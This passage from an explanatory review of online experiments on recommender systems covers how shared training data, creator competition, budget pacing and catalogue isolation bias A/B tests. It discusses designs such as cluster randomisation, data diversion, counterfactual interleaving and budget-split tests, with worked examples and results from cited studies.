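Countries work as clusters, meaning groups of users who learn mostly from one another, because people tend to watch what others in their country watch. The clusters are imperfect because some videos are watched in more than one country, and the team used this overlap to test whether the treatment affected control countries. They estimated how much viewing in any two countries had overlapped before the experiment, essentially by multiplying the two countries' viewing of each video and adding up the products over all videos. A control country's exposure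 is its overlap with the treated countries. If training data carries the effect across borders, control countries with more exposure should start watching more new content, even though their own policy hasn't changed.

Compared with the period before the test, consumption of recent content increased more in control countries with more exposure, and the relationship was roughly linear, as the model predicts. In treated countries, the correlation was close to zero.

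The flat line suggests that γ(1,1) and γ(1,0) are about equal for this outcome, meaning that a country that already gets the boost gains little when its neighbours get it too. If γ(1,0) were 3 instead of 1 in the invented example, the ordinary test would show 0 instead of −1, and the whole error of 1 minute would come from the control group. A platform that checked only for bias in its treatment group would miss this error.

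The study's main weakness, which Brennan and colleagues acknowledge, is that comparing countries before and during the experiment does not provide fully rigorous evidence about how the quality of the clusters affects the bias. The overlap between control and treated countries is not random. People in countries that share a language tend to watch the same videos, and a football tournament or an election in one of those countries could raise interest in new content in all of them. The flat line in treated countries counts somewhat against that explanation, since a shared event should have shown up there too. The effect could also have spread by routes other than training data. For example, creators in treated countries might have responded to the boost by uploading more, and some of those videos would have reached viewers elsewhere.

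The experiment also measured consumption of new content, which the boost was designed to raise, not total viewing or retention. It is therefore good evidence that a change in one country can alter recommendations in another, but it does not show how often this effect is big enough to reverse a launch decision. The paper also does not report a user-level test of the same boost, which would have shown how much error the country design avoided.

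### Clustering, diversion and co-diversion

Brennan and colleagues argue that a test should include the feedback loop between an algorithm and its own data, because that loop will remain after launch, but should suppress the loop between the two competing algorithms. They compare three designs that try to do this.

Cluster randomisation, as in the country test, leaves the training pool unchanged and assigns whole groups of similar users to one version. Only the part of the error that crosses cluster boundaries remains. If 80% of each user's weight in the invented example fell inside the user's own cluster, the error would be 20% of −2, or −0.4, and the test would show +0.6 when the true effect is +1. If only half of the weight fell inside, the test would show 0.

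Randomizing by country gives a less precise estimate than randomizing by user. Brennan and colleagues expect the typical error to grow roughly with the square root of the number of users per cluster. For 10 million users in 100 equally large countries, that is a factor of about 316. This is close to the worst case, in which the outcomes of everyone in a country move together, but the standard formula for clustered samples gives a factor of 10 even if the correlation between two people in the same country is only 0.001. Real countries also differ enormously in size, which increases the error further. A platform that relies on detecting changes of a tenth of a percent can't test many ideas this way.

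Data diversion randomises individual users, as in an ordinary test, but trains each arm's algorithm only on data from that arm's users. No data crosses over, so precision might seem to be the only worry. However, each algorithm now learns from half as much data as it would have after a launch. In the invented example, treatment users average 49 + 1.5 = 50.5 and control users 50 + 0.5 = 50.5, so the measured difference is 0. That is better than −1 but still short of +1, because the new policy's main advantage is the value of its data, and the test has halved it. (The model probably overstates this loss, since most algorithms gain less from the second half of their data than from the first.)

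Diversion is much less accurate when the arms are unequal in size. With 10% of users on the new policy, treatment users average 49 + 0.3 = 49.3 and control users 50 + 0.9 = 50.9, a difference of −1.6. Even if both arms ran the old policy, the smaller one would be 0.8 minutes behind. The remedy is to give the control arm 10% of users too, and leave the other 80% on the old policy but out of the analysis. Some platforms also train both arms on the large group's data, as YouTube did when it tested the value of exploration. This improves the models but brings back some of the shared-data bias, so the error falls between those of the ordinary and diverted tests.

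Diversion also takes engineering effort. The platform has to train, store and serve a separate copy of each model for every test, which Zheng and Zhao say can be prohibitively expensive at scale. If the ranking uses the number of likes a post has received, the platform must also count the likes from each arm separately.

Co-diversion, or two-sided isolation, also divides the videos, so that treatment users see only treatment videos and control users see only control videos. This blocks more of the routes by which the arms affect each other, but each algorithm now has half of the catalogue as well as half of the data. Brennan and colleagues represent this with the catalogue term, which is larger for algorithms that make better use of a wide choice of videos. Suppose the full catalogue is worth 1.0 minute under the new policy and 0.4 under the old one. The launch effect is then +1.6, but a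 co-diverted test would show +0.3. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that isolation on the photo and video app Snapchat reduced viewing of new content even when both arms ran the same policy.

Brennan and colleagues also ran simulations, because the formulas leave out how a system develops over time. In these, 100 users chose among items over 100 periods, and 10 new items appeared in each period, so the recommender always had something unfamiliar to learn about. After 10 periods of random recommendations, the researchers randomised users between two of four algorithms. The four recommended, respectively, the best available item, a random item, items similar to those the user had already chosen, and items that similar users had chosen. The outcome was how often users took up an item.

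To find the true result for an algorithm, the researchers ran it in both arms. An ordinary test was biased for most pairs of algorithms, and in the worst cases it exaggerated an algorithm's take-up rate almost tenfold. All three designs reduced the error. In the main setting, co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least, though the ranking depended on which algorithms the researchers compared and on the parameter for user preferences. Clustering had the advantage of not introducing an error in the opposite direction by giving the algorithms too little data. The simulated catalogue had 1,000 items, so the results can't settle which design is best for a platform with billions, but they show that no design is best in every setting.

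Another idea is to switch all users between the two versions, for instance on alternate days, so that everyone is on the same version at any given time. But Tuesday's model has learned from Monday's data, so the version used on Monday still affects Tuesday's results.

### Using the other arm's data with weights

Data diversion discards everything the other arm collects, although much of it may be what the algorithm would have collected itself. Si's weighted training keeps all the data and reweights it to match the mix each arm would have collected. Suppose long videos make up 60% of views in the treatment group and 40% in the control group, and the groups are equally large. Half of the pooled views are then of long videos. The treatment's model should learn from a 60–40 mix, so Si gives each long-video view a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each short-video view a weight of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For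 the control's model, long-video views get a weight of 0.8 and short-video views 1.2.

This is importance weighting again, applied to training data. The effective sample size is 96% of the pooled data, compared with 50% under diversion, which in effect gives each arm's own data a weight of 2 and the other arm's a weight of 0. Si proves that importance weighting has the smallest average squared weight among all weightings that restore the right mix.

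In practice the platform doesn't know the probabilities, so it trains a separate classifier to predict from each view's features whether the view came from the treatment or the control. The predicted probability of treatment, divided by the treatment share, is the view's weight in training the treatment's model. With an even split, if the arms show entirely different videos, the weights become 2 and 0, and the method is equivalent to diversion. It helps least when a new policy explores content that the old one never shows, because the other arm's log then contains almost no useful training data.

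Si simulated a platform that chooses one video for each user from 50 long and 50 short candidates. The test compared a weight of 10 on the predicted finishing rate with a weight of 9. Si ran this test 100 times for each method, then ran another 100 tests in which both arms used the same weight. Each run had 1.28 million users. A good method would have a false positive rate of about 5% in the last column of the table.

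| Training method | Average error in the effect on viewing time | Spread of the estimates over 100 tests | False positives with identical arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | −0.059 | 0.009 | 7% |
| No retraining during the test | −0.047 | 0.008 | 6% |
| Data diversion | +0.008 | 0.042 | 65% |
| Weighted training | −0.005 | 0.012 | 9% |

Pooling gives consistent but wrong estimates. Their average error is about seven times the standard error of 0.008 that an analyst would report. The error was this large even though the policies were so similar that their views were hard to tell apart. The classifier trained to do so scored 0.96, where guessing scores 1.00 and lower is better.

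Freezing the models during the test takes few resources and stops the arms from influencing each other, but it barely reduces the error because the new policy is tested with a model trained on the old policy's data. After a launch, the model would soon be trained on data from the new policy.

Under diversion, two copies of a model train on separate data and drift apart by chance, and every user in an arm is affected by that arm's copy. The usual confidence interval misses this source of variation because it treats users as independent. The true spread was five times what the standard formula implied, so an analyst who used diversion with that formula would have found a "significant" difference in viewing time between identical policies 65% of the time.

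Weighted training does far better than diversion, but its confidence intervals are also too narrow for some outcomes. For the share of short videos among those recommended, it gave false positives 45% of the time, compared with 94% for diversion. Si calls for new ways to estimate the variance. The method also needs two full models plus the classifier, and Brennan and colleagues doubt that platforms can easily estimate the probabilities it relies on. Si answers that a rough classifier is enough. That was true in the simulation, which had 10 features per view, but a real recommender may have billions.

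### Filtering the other arm's data

A simpler compromise is to keep some of the other arm's records and drop the rest. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, developed such a filter at Dable, a Korean advertising company that bids for ad space in automated auctions. The two models can differ both in which ad they choose and in how much they bid, and a record enters Dable's log only if its bid wins. The filter replays each control record through the treatment's model and keeps the record if that model would have ranked the same ad high enough and would not have bid much less.

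The team measured distortion by comparing each trained model's choices with those of a reference model that had served all the traffic. In their simulation, the distortion was 6.61 with pooled data, 0.80 with diversion and 0.51 with a strict filter that kept only records where both models chose the same ad (in thousandths of a standard measure of the distance between two policies). That filter kept 22% of the other arm's records. In this setting, most of the shared data increased distortion, but the filtered records reduced it.

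They then tried to measure the bias on live traffic, which few others have done. For two days, a reference model served all of one advertiser's traffic on one ad exchange and trained only on its own data. For the next two days, it split the traffic equally with the old model, producing a mixed log. The reference and four versions trained in different ways were then frozen and run side by side for three days, each on 20% of traffic. The four versions were judged by how close they came to the reference rather than by their business results.

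Cost per click was 19.58 (in local currency) under the reference model, 20.02 with a filter on bids alone, and 24.94 with a looser filter on both bids and ads. Pooling gave 9.73 and diversion 10.74. The order is what Oh and colleagues hoped for, but the intervals are very wide. The reference interval runs from 13.33 to 32.16 and overlaps all the others, and the interval for the looser filter extends to 131.49. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a few days with one advertiser can't establish the size of the gaps. The procedure may be more useful than these numbers because it provides a reference for testing any fix for shared training data. However, the company must first hand all of its traffic to an unproven model.

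### When the new policy needs scale

So far, treatment and control have affected each other only through data. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, group this with other effects under the name algorithm adaptation bias, which is the gap between the difference an experiment measures and the effect of a launch once users, creators and models have settled. Their other examples include new videos and creators held back by a lack of scale, and multiplayer games without enough treated players online.

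They report two sets of cases from live experiments. In the first, the platform launched a new format for thumbnails, the small images that represent each item, in two phases for different groups of users. Both times, the test before launch showed no significant effect, but the analysis afterwards showed a positive one. Creators may have redesigned their images to suit the new format, and items that benefited may then have gained more clicks and, in turn, more exposure. In the second, changes to ranking formulas produced small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch.

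Chance alone would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because companies mostly launch changes whose test results were high partly by luck. That makes the ranking cases more persuasive than they first appear. But Zheng and Zhao give no figures and don't explain how they separated the effects after launch from other changes over the same period. The thumbnail case could be mostly due to creators, with training data playing hardly any part. To tell the causes apart, Zheng and Zhao suggest tracking which items gained exposure as the rollout grew, how engagement with those items developed, and whether exposure became more or less concentrated on already popular items.

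### When a biased test still picks the better algorithm

A company that only has to choose between two algorithms can tolerate an error in the size of the estimated effect if the sign is right. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, work out when the sign is right. They model each recommender as a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options, observes the reward, and uses it to make later choices. The algorithm has to balance exploration (trying options to learn about them) against exploitation (choosing what looks best so far). Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always picking the best option.

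Suppose video A gets a click 80% of the time and video B 20%. A greedy algorithm shows each once, then always shows the one with the higher click rate so far. With probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, A gets no click on its first showing and B gets one. A's rate is then 0 and B's will always be above 0, so the algorithm never shows A again. Over a million views, this case alone loses an average of at least 24,000 clicks compared with always showing A. A standard bound shows that UCB, an algorithm that gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried, loses fewer than 200 clicks on average over the same million views.

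In an A/B test with pooled data, the greedy algorithm also learns from the results when the careful one shows A. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs. The careful algorithm's regret continues to grow slowly because it keeps exploring. The test therefore favours the greedy algorithm, although launching it would be a serious mistake.

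The sign is still correct in the opposite case, where the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much. Seeing the other arm's data doesn't stop it from trying bad options too often, so it looks worse in the test and would be worse after a launch. Li and colleagues prove this for two standard families of algorithms, UCB and one that picks at random a certain share of the time. In simulations, the sign was also correct when the two algorithms differed only in the accuracy of their initial beliefs about the options.

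Sharing data favours the arm that explores less, which in the invented example is the old policy. If the boost for new videos wins anyway, the platform can be fairly confident that it is better. If the boost loses, the platform can't tell whether it explores too much or the old policy benefited from its discoveries, so a result of −1 could come from a bad policy or a good one.

Li and colleagues propose watching the average over all users as the apparent winner gets more traffic. That average should improve, and a fall is a warning sign of the dangerous case. In the table of invented averages, the old policy appears to win by a minute at every stage, yet the overall average is lowest when everybody has it, so this check would detect the problem. However, a drop could also come from the season, because the stages of a rollout happen at different times. The warning may also come late. In their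 simulation of the greedy algorithm against UCB, total regret rose sharply only when the greedy algorithm had about 96% of the traffic, by which point most companies would consider the launch finished.

Their model gives every user the same tastes, whereas real recommenders personalise because tastes differ. The more a system personalises, the less one person's data should affect another's recommendations, and a completely separate model for each user would remove shared-data bias. The model also leaves out inventory limits and friends who influence each other. Li and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no experimental design can get the sign of the difference right for every possible pair of algorithms.

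## When creators compete for the same views: tests on short-video platforms

A small platform has 100 creators who share 1,000 views a day, or 10 each. Its engineers test a policy that moves a creator's videos up the feed by applying it to 50 creators chosen at random. The boosted creators now get 14 views each and the others get 6, a measured gain of 133%. If the platform then boosts all 100 creators equally, the order of the videos doesn't change, so each creator is back at 10 views and the launch has no effect on views.

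The total was fixed at 1,000 views, and the boost moved 200 of them from creators in the control group to creators in the treatment group. The comparison counts each of those 200 views twice, as a gain for the treatment group and a loss for the control group. Training each arm's model on separate data would not have prevented this error, because learning did not cause it.

Platforms still have good reasons to randomise creators. Some changes apply to a creator's whole account, such as a cap on how much exposure one advertiser can buy. Others aim to keep creators active. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Creator-Side Recommender System* that at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, a few videos receive most of the exposure and creators who get little feedback become less active. A test that randomises viewers can't show whether a policy keeps creators posting, because every creator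 has viewers in both groups.

### Counting per creator or per view

An analyst who notices that the boosted creators got more views could compare outcomes per view instead of per creator. Suppose the outcome is likes and all videos are equally good. Of the 1,000 daily views, 500 come from keen viewers, who like 20% of what they see, and 500 come from casual viewers, who like 5%. The total is 125 likes a day under either policy, so the launch effect on likes is also zero. The test result depends on which viewers the boost influences most.

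| Where the boosted creators' 700 views come from | Measured difference in likes per creator | Measured difference in likes per view | Launch effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 keen, 350 casual | +133% | 0% | 0% |
| 400 keen, 300 casual | +217% | +36% | 0% |
| 300 keen, 400 casual | +78% | −24% | 0% |

*Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls the error from unequal numbers of views content exposure bias, and the error from unequal audiences viewer selection bias. Counting per view removes only content exposure bias, which is enough in the top row but turns a false gain into a false loss in the bottom row. An analyst with only the test data could not tell which row applied.

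### Merging two rankings into one feed

A viewer sees a single feed, so a test that randomises creators has to combine two rankings into one list. A simple method is to reserve some places at random for treated videos and the rest for control videos, and let each policy fill its own places. Wang and Ba of LinkedIn show in *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) that this method fails even when the two policies are identical. If the four best videos for a viewer all come from control creators, they should take the top four places. If every other place is reserved for treated videos, weaker videos appear between them, and the viewer gets a feed that neither policy would produce.

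Counterfactual interleaving avoids this by working out where each video would appear if its own policy applied to everyone. The steps for one viewer's feed are as follows.

1. The system ranks all the videos with the old policy. A control creator's video, C, comes 3rd and a treated creator's video, T, comes 6th.
2. It ranks all the videos again with the new policy. Now C comes 5th and T comes 2nd.
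3. It puts C in 3rd place, its position under the old policy, and T in 2nd place, its position under the new one.
4. It fills the remaining places with videos from creators outside the test, whom the analysts ignore.

If the engineers had tested their boost this way, T would have competed only against other boosted videos and gained nothing. Both groups would have averaged about 10 views.

The design creates a conflict when it assigns two videos to the same position. The Facebook Marketplace team that introduced it in 2020 kept conflicts rare by putting only about 1% of sellers in each group, and resolved those that occurred at random. Few platforms have enough traffic to detect an effect with groups that small, so Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace*, allowed larger groups and still resolved conflicts at random.

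Wang and Ba point out that when a treated video and a control video belong in the same place, choosing between them with a fair coin puts the smaller group at a disadvantage. Suppose 5% of creators are in the treatment and 95% in the control. A treated video that belongs in 1st place ties with a control video 95% of the time, so it loses its place in about 47.5% of feeds. A control video that belongs in 1st place ties with a treated video only 5% of the time and loses its place in about 2.5%. The test would therefore make the new policy look worse than it is. Wang and Ba instead order videos by the places they belong in and give the smaller group a better chance of winning a tie.

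### Modelling the recommender's choice

Zhan and colleagues correct the analysis without changing the feed. They run an ordinary creator-randomised test, use the data to model how the recommender picks a video, and then calculate what it would pick if every creator were in the treatment or none were. They built the method for promoted videos, where creators pay for exposure and the system chooses one video for each promotional slot.

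For viewer v and candidate video c, the model assumes a score of

s₀(v,c) + W × s₁(v,c) + noise,

where s₀ is the score under the old algorithm, s₁ is the change the new algorithm makes, and W is 1 if the creator is in the treatment and 0 otherwise. The system shows the video with the highest score. With a standard assumption about the shape of the noise, the chance that it shows video k is

exp(s₀ₖ + Wₖ s₁ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(s₀ⱼ + Wⱼ s₁ⱼ),

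where the sum runs over all the candidates. Competition enters through the denominator, since raising one video's score lowers every other video's chance.

Suppose each slot can show either a type A video, which 10% of viewers like, or a type B video, which 5% like. The old algorithm scores them equally, so each appears half the time and 7.5% of views end in a like. The new algorithm adds 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) to A's score only. After a launch, A would appear 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the time and 8.75% of views would end in a like, a launch effect of +1.25 percentage points.

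In a test with half of the creators treated, 56% of views go to treated videos. Counting per creator gives an effect of +2.5 points, twice the true effect, and counting per view gives about +0.5. The per-view figure is wrong even though all viewers in this example are alike, because in many slots a treated video competes with an untreated one, which never happens after a launch. But we can estimate from the same data that treatment triples A's odds against B. Using that odds ratio in the formula, first with every W set to 1 and then with every W set to 0, recovers the true effect of +1.25 points.

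In practice, neural networks learn s₀ and s₁ from the logs, by predicting which candidate the system showed. Another model predicts how the viewer responds to the video. Such models are never exact, so Zhan and colleagues add a correction to the estimate for each slot:

corrected estimate = μ − ∇μᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ.

Here μ is the effect calculated from the models, and ∇ℓ measures how far the models' predictions were from what happened in that slot. The other two terms convert that error into a change in the estimate. ∇μ is how sensitive μ is to each score, and H is how much information the random assignment provides about each score. This is similar to the doubly robust method for old logs.

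Plain importance weighting would need no model, but it could use only slots whose candidates were all treated or all untreated. With 15 candidates, each equally likely to be treated or untreated, that is one slot in 16,384. Zhan and colleagues compared the methods in 100 simulated tests with eight candidates per slot and a true effect of 0.033. On average, counting per creator was off by 4.32, counting per view by 0.89 and the corrected model by 0.0004. Importance weighting was right on average, but its estimates had a spread of 2.3, about 70 times the effect.

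### The test on Weixin Channels

Zhan and colleagues also tried the method on Weixin Channels, the short-video service inside China's largest messaging app. For eight days in 2024, the platform split its viewers and about a million promoted videos into three equal groups, and viewers saw promoted videos only from their own group. In the first group, the platform ran the ordinary test, with half of the creators on a new promotional algorithm. It used only the new algorithm in the second group and only the old one in the third, and the difference between those two groups served as the benchmark.

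In the ordinary test, treated videos received 56% of views, and their viewers differed from the control videos' viewers by 7% to 9% on four traits that predict engagement. The researchers measured three yes-or-no engagement outcomes, which they do not name for confidentiality reasons.

| Outcome | Benchmark | Ordinary test, per creator and per view | Choice model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No significant effect | Significant gain | No significant effect |
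| 2 | Significant loss | Significant gain | Significant loss |
| 3 | Gain | Gain | Gain |

Outcome 2 matters most because the ordinary test would have led the company to launch an algorithm that made things worse. The experiment shows that competition for exposure can reverse the sign of a result on live traffic, but a single experiment on one platform can't show how often this happens.

The model's success is also specific to this setting. The new algorithm acted at the re-ranking stage, where about 15 candidates were left, and the fitted model predicted the system's choices very accurately (0.97 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1). Zhan and colleagues consider the method less suitable for the retrieval stage, where the pool of candidates is enormous. They also assume that what a viewer saw earlier doesn't affect their response. This is reasonable for promoted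 videos, which seldom appear close together, but less so for an ordinary feed.

### When the morning's views change the afternoon's

Interleaving and the choice model both treat each visit as a separate competition, but many systems take into account how much exposure an item has already had. When an advertiser sets a daily budget, a pacing algorithm raises the ad's bid if spending is behind schedule and lowers it if spending is ahead. Shops pace their sales to match their stock, and video platforms control how quickly a new video accumulates views.

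Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms*, show how pacing undermines counterfactual interleaving. Suppose a pacing rule multiplies each ad's score by the share of its budget it has left, and a new policy makes ads spend faster by winning slots from ordinary videos. By noon, the treated ads have spent 60% of their budgets and all other ads 40%. To place a treated ad, the system ranks every ad under the new policy, but it multiplies the treated ad's score by 0.4 and most of its rivals' scores by 0.6, so the treated ad lands too low. After a launch, all ads would have spent 60% by noon, so every score would be multiplied by 0.4.

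Control ads have the opposite advantage, because some of their rivals have run down their budgets. Zhu and colleagues prove that both errors shrink the measured difference when the true effect is positive and the pacing rule slows down whatever is ahead. In the ordinary test of a ranking change, treated ads also crowd out control ads, which enlarges the measured difference, so the direction of the total error is unclear.

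They met the problem in a test at Tencent, the company that owns Weixin. The platform's predictions of how well ads would perform tended to be too high. To compensate, it compared each ad's predicted and actual results during the day and multiplied the ad's score by a factor, which fell below 1 if the predictions had been too high. The factor swung about a lot because clicks are partly chance, so the team wrote a new version with a narrower range. Simulations favoured it. An interleaved test, with 10% of ads in each group, gave these results:

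| Outcome | Measured difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising spend | −23% | −34% to −12% |
| Views | −27% | −38% to −15% |
| Value of goods sold | −21% | −34% to −9% |

Zhu and colleagues blame the running comparison. The narrower range cut the treated ads' inflated scores by less, so these ads built up a larger excess of predicted over actual results, and the formula then marked them down further. To check, they calculated the factor the new version would give every ad in every group. The averages were nearly identical across groups early in the day, but by evening the treated ads' average had dropped well below the others.

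The same check works for any interleaved test. Randomly assigned groups should have the same average rank under the same algorithm, so a gap that widens during the test means that the groups' histories are affecting the result. The check can detect this effect but not measure its size. Tencent had no separate worlds to compare with, so nobody knows how much of the 23% drop was false.

### Splitting the budget

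When the scarce resource is money, a platform can divide it between the treatment and control groups. Liu, Mao and Kang (2020) describe how LinkedIn does this for advertising in *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*. In one of their examples, an advertiser has $100 and pays $20 each time a member sees the ad. LinkedIn improves its matching of ads to members and tests the change on half of the members without dividing the budget. If four of the five ads now go to treated members, the test shows $80 of revenue from the treatment group and $20 from the control group. But the advertiser was already spending the whole $100, so launching the change would bring in no extra revenue.

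In a budget-split test, the platform randomly divides its members into two halves and gives each half its own copy of every advertising campaign, with half of the budget. One half gets the new matching and the other gets the old. The advertiser spends $50 in each half, and the measured difference is zero. Each copy also has its own spending record and pacing algorithm, so the pacing loop runs within each half as it would after a launch. The test therefore accounts for the kind of carry-over from morning to afternoon that Zhu and colleagues describe.

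Liu and colleagues compared budget-split tests with other designs on two of the company's marketplaces. When a budget-split test would detect an effect 80% of the time, a test that randomised campaigns would detect it 5% of the time in one marketplace and 12% in the other. Switching the whole marketplace back and forth between versions would detect it about 5% of the time in both, no better than chance. Ordinary tests that randomised members typically overestimated effects by one to two times. The team had not yet seen one get the sign wrong, though they say it could happen if a change helped campaigns short of money and hurt the rest.

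The design needs a budget that divides smoothly. In the example, each $50 half would buy two and a half ads, which is a problem for that advertiser but negligible for a campaign that buys thousands. The design also does not work for tests of how creators behave, because a creator, unlike a campaign, cannot be split into two copies. If a creator posts more after a good week, both halves of the audience would see the extra posts.

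### Giving each arm its own creators

A platform can measure creators' behaviour without competition between arms by showing each arm's viewers only that arm's creators, a design called two-sided isolation. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, describe how Google did this on a platform with billions of users. Google gave each arm the same percentage of the videos as of the users, and often kept all of a creator's videos in one arm.

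The new policy reserved one place in the feed for recent or little-watched videos. Over a month, the number of different videos with more than 1,000 daily views rose by 7.2%, and time spent on small creators' videos rose by 5.5%. Total time on the platform fell by 0.12%. If the test had divided only the users, a new video that became popular in the treatment arm would have spread to the control arm, and the number of videos discovered would have risen in both.

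Wang and colleagues argue that an isolated test gives the same effect as a full launch, because showing x% of the videos to x% of the users keeps supply and demand in proportion. A Snapchat experiment by Shen and colleagues casts doubt on this. Each viewer has fewer videos to choose from, even though the proportions stay the same.

They ran the same recommendation policy in three isolated arms. One gave 10% of viewers access to 70% of creators, and served as the reference. Another gave a different 10% of viewers access to 10% of creators. A small cell paired 2% of viewers with 2% of creators. The restriction applied to exploration content, meaning new posts and posts that few people had seen. Since the policy never differed, any gap in engagement came from the design. The experiment ran for two months, and these are the results for one week near the end, relative to the reference:

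| Engagement with exploration content | 10% of viewers, 10% of creators | 2% of viewers, 2% of creators |
|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | −1.2% | −7.6% |
| View time | −12.3% | −29.8% |
| Views of 10 seconds or more | −16.7% | −38.5% |
| Posts watched to the end | −19.0% | −41.8% |

Viewers opened nearly as many posts in the 10% arm but stayed with fewer of them, which is consistent with the best available post being a worse match. In the week before the experiment, the arms differed by at most about 1% on these measures. Viewers also spent 0.4% more time on established posts, which the design did not restrict, so they had not lost interest in the app.

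A shortage of candidates does not explain the loss either. In a separate run, the filter removed many more posts in the thin arms, but the system refilled the list and the ranking model scored nearly as many candidates as before.

### Why a bigger catalogue does not help

A platform with a hundred million posts might seem safe, since a tenth of them is still ten million. Shen and colleagues show that this depends on how the quality of matches is distributed. Let u be how well a post suits a particular viewer, measured on a scale such as expected viewing time, and suppose the recommender shows the best of the n posts available. Suppose also that quality has a heavy tail, which means that the chance of a post exceeding a high value x falls off as a power of x:

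P(u > x) = x^(−α).

Among n posts, the expected number that exceed x is n × x^(−α). The best post lies roughly where this number equals 1, at x = n^(1/α). If isolation leaves a fraction p of the posts, the best of those is roughly (pn)^(1/α). The exact average of the best post has an extra constant in front, which is the same in both cases. The share of quality that the viewer loses is therefore

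L(p) = 1 − (pn)^(1/α) / n^(1/α) = 1 − p^(1/α).

The size of the catalogue, n, cancels out. A larger catalogue has better posts at the top, but the platform also loses proportionally more when it removes 90% of the catalogue.

Removing posts at random reduces enjoyment more when the tail index α is small, because rare, exceptionally good matches then account for much of the enjoyment. The reference arm in the experiment already had only 70% of creators, so the 10% arm had 0.10/0.70 = 1/7 as many. Setting 1 − (1/7)^(1/α) equal to the measured 12.3% loss of view time gives α = 14.9. The same calculation for completed views gives α = 9.2.

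With these values, an arm with half of the creators would lose an estimated 1 − 0.5^(1/14.9) = 4.5% of exploration view time relative to the whole catalogue, and an arm with a tenth of them would lose 14.3%. For completed views, the losses would be 7.3% and 22.1%.

Under other distributions, the loss shrinks as the catalogue grows. If match quality has an upper limit, a large catalogue has many posts close to it, and the loss approaches zero as n grows. If quality follows an exponential distribution, the loss is about ln(1/p) / (ln n + 0.58), which falls slowly. Keeping a tenth of the posts then reduces match quality by 24% with 10,000 candidates and by 16% with a million.

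One comparison is not enough to tell which distribution is right, because any formula with one unknown can fit a single number. Shen and colleagues chose a heavy-tailed distribution as the cautious assumption. They argue that the choice matters little in practice, since under the lognormal, another plausible distribution, a pool 100 times larger would reduce a 19% loss only to about 17%.

They tested the formula in two ways. For the 2% cell, it predicted a 21.3% loss of view time, but the actual loss was 29.8%, probably because so few suitable posts remained that the system filled the gaps with poor ones, a situation the formula does not cover. In a separate experiment, they hid a random 10% of the catalogue from each viewer, established posts included. The formula predicted a 0.7% fall in view time and a 1.1% fall in completed views. The measured falls were 1.2% and 0.9%, each plus or minus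 about 0.7 points. These results fit the formula, but they would also fit it with a range of other values of α.

The heavy losses apply to exploration content. Shen and colleagues estimate that the effect on the whole feed is about a tenth as large, so most viewers in an isolated arm would hardly notice it. The losses are a bigger concern for experimenters, because tests of how to promote new creators use the measures that are most affected.

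In a real test, both arms have equally reduced catalogues, so the losses largely cancel when the analyst compares them. If Weixin's viewers responded as Snapchat's did, each of the three worlds in Zhan's experiment would have lost about 7% of this kind of viewing, and the comparison between them could still be sound. The losses don't cancel when the new policy makes better use of a large catalogue than the old one does. The catalogue term in Brennan and colleagues' model represents this difference.

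### Checking the cost before the test

Shen and colleagues recommend measuring the cost of isolation before launching any isolated experiment. The team first decides how much loss it will tolerate, then runs a short trial with the current policy in every arm, comparing a thin arm with one that has most of the catalogue. The result gives a value of α for each measure. Solving the loss formula for p gives the smallest share of creators and viewers that each arm needs to keep the loss below a tolerance ε:

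p = (1 − ε)^α.

| Tolerated loss | Share per arm for view time (α = 14.9) | Share per arm for completed views (α = 9.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 62% |
| 10% | 21% | 38% |

An isolated test on Snapchat can't keep the loss of completed views below 5%, because each of the two arms would need 62% of the platform. Even if a 10% loss is acceptable, the platform can run only one or two such tests at a time. If the share from the formula is too small to detect the effect the team is looking for, each arm needs a larger share.

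The team should also log how many suitable candidates survive the filter before the system refills the list, because a full list can still contain poor matches. If that number falls too low, the arms need more creators. The team should size the test by the measured loss, not by the total number of posts on the platform, because it cannot know that its own matches have a more favorable distribution.

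If no share of up to half of the platform passes these checks, the way the design fails suggests what to do next. A test that only lacks statistical power can run for longer. If thinning itself does the damage, the team needs a design that keeps the catalogue whole for each viewer:

- Cluster randomisation suits a catalogue that falls into nearly separate groups, such as languages, since viewers keep almost everything they would have watched.
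- A budget-split test suits a change that works through a shared budget or quota.
- Switching the whole platform between versions suits a market that is steady over time and a change whose effects do not linger.

Counterfactual interleaving and the choice model also avoid splitting the catalogue, though Shen and colleagues do not list them among their alternatives. As a last resort, Shen and colleagues suggest an ordinary test that randomises only one side. They advise using it to find the direction of the effect and working out beforehand which way competition is likely to shift the result. On Weixin Channels, a test of this kind gave the wrong direction for one outcome in three.

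## When creators change what they make: Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Besides competing for views, creators adapt what they make to the ranking rule, which changes the content available to every user. In the best-documented case, Facebook announced on 11 January 2018 that its main feed, the News Feed, would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

### What Facebook changed

Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, set out the plan in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. It would now also predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and show those higher, along with posts from friends and family. Posts from publishers and businesses would get less space. Schmidt (2018), writing for the journalism site Nieman Lab, reported that news was planned to fall from about 5% of the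 feed to about 4%.

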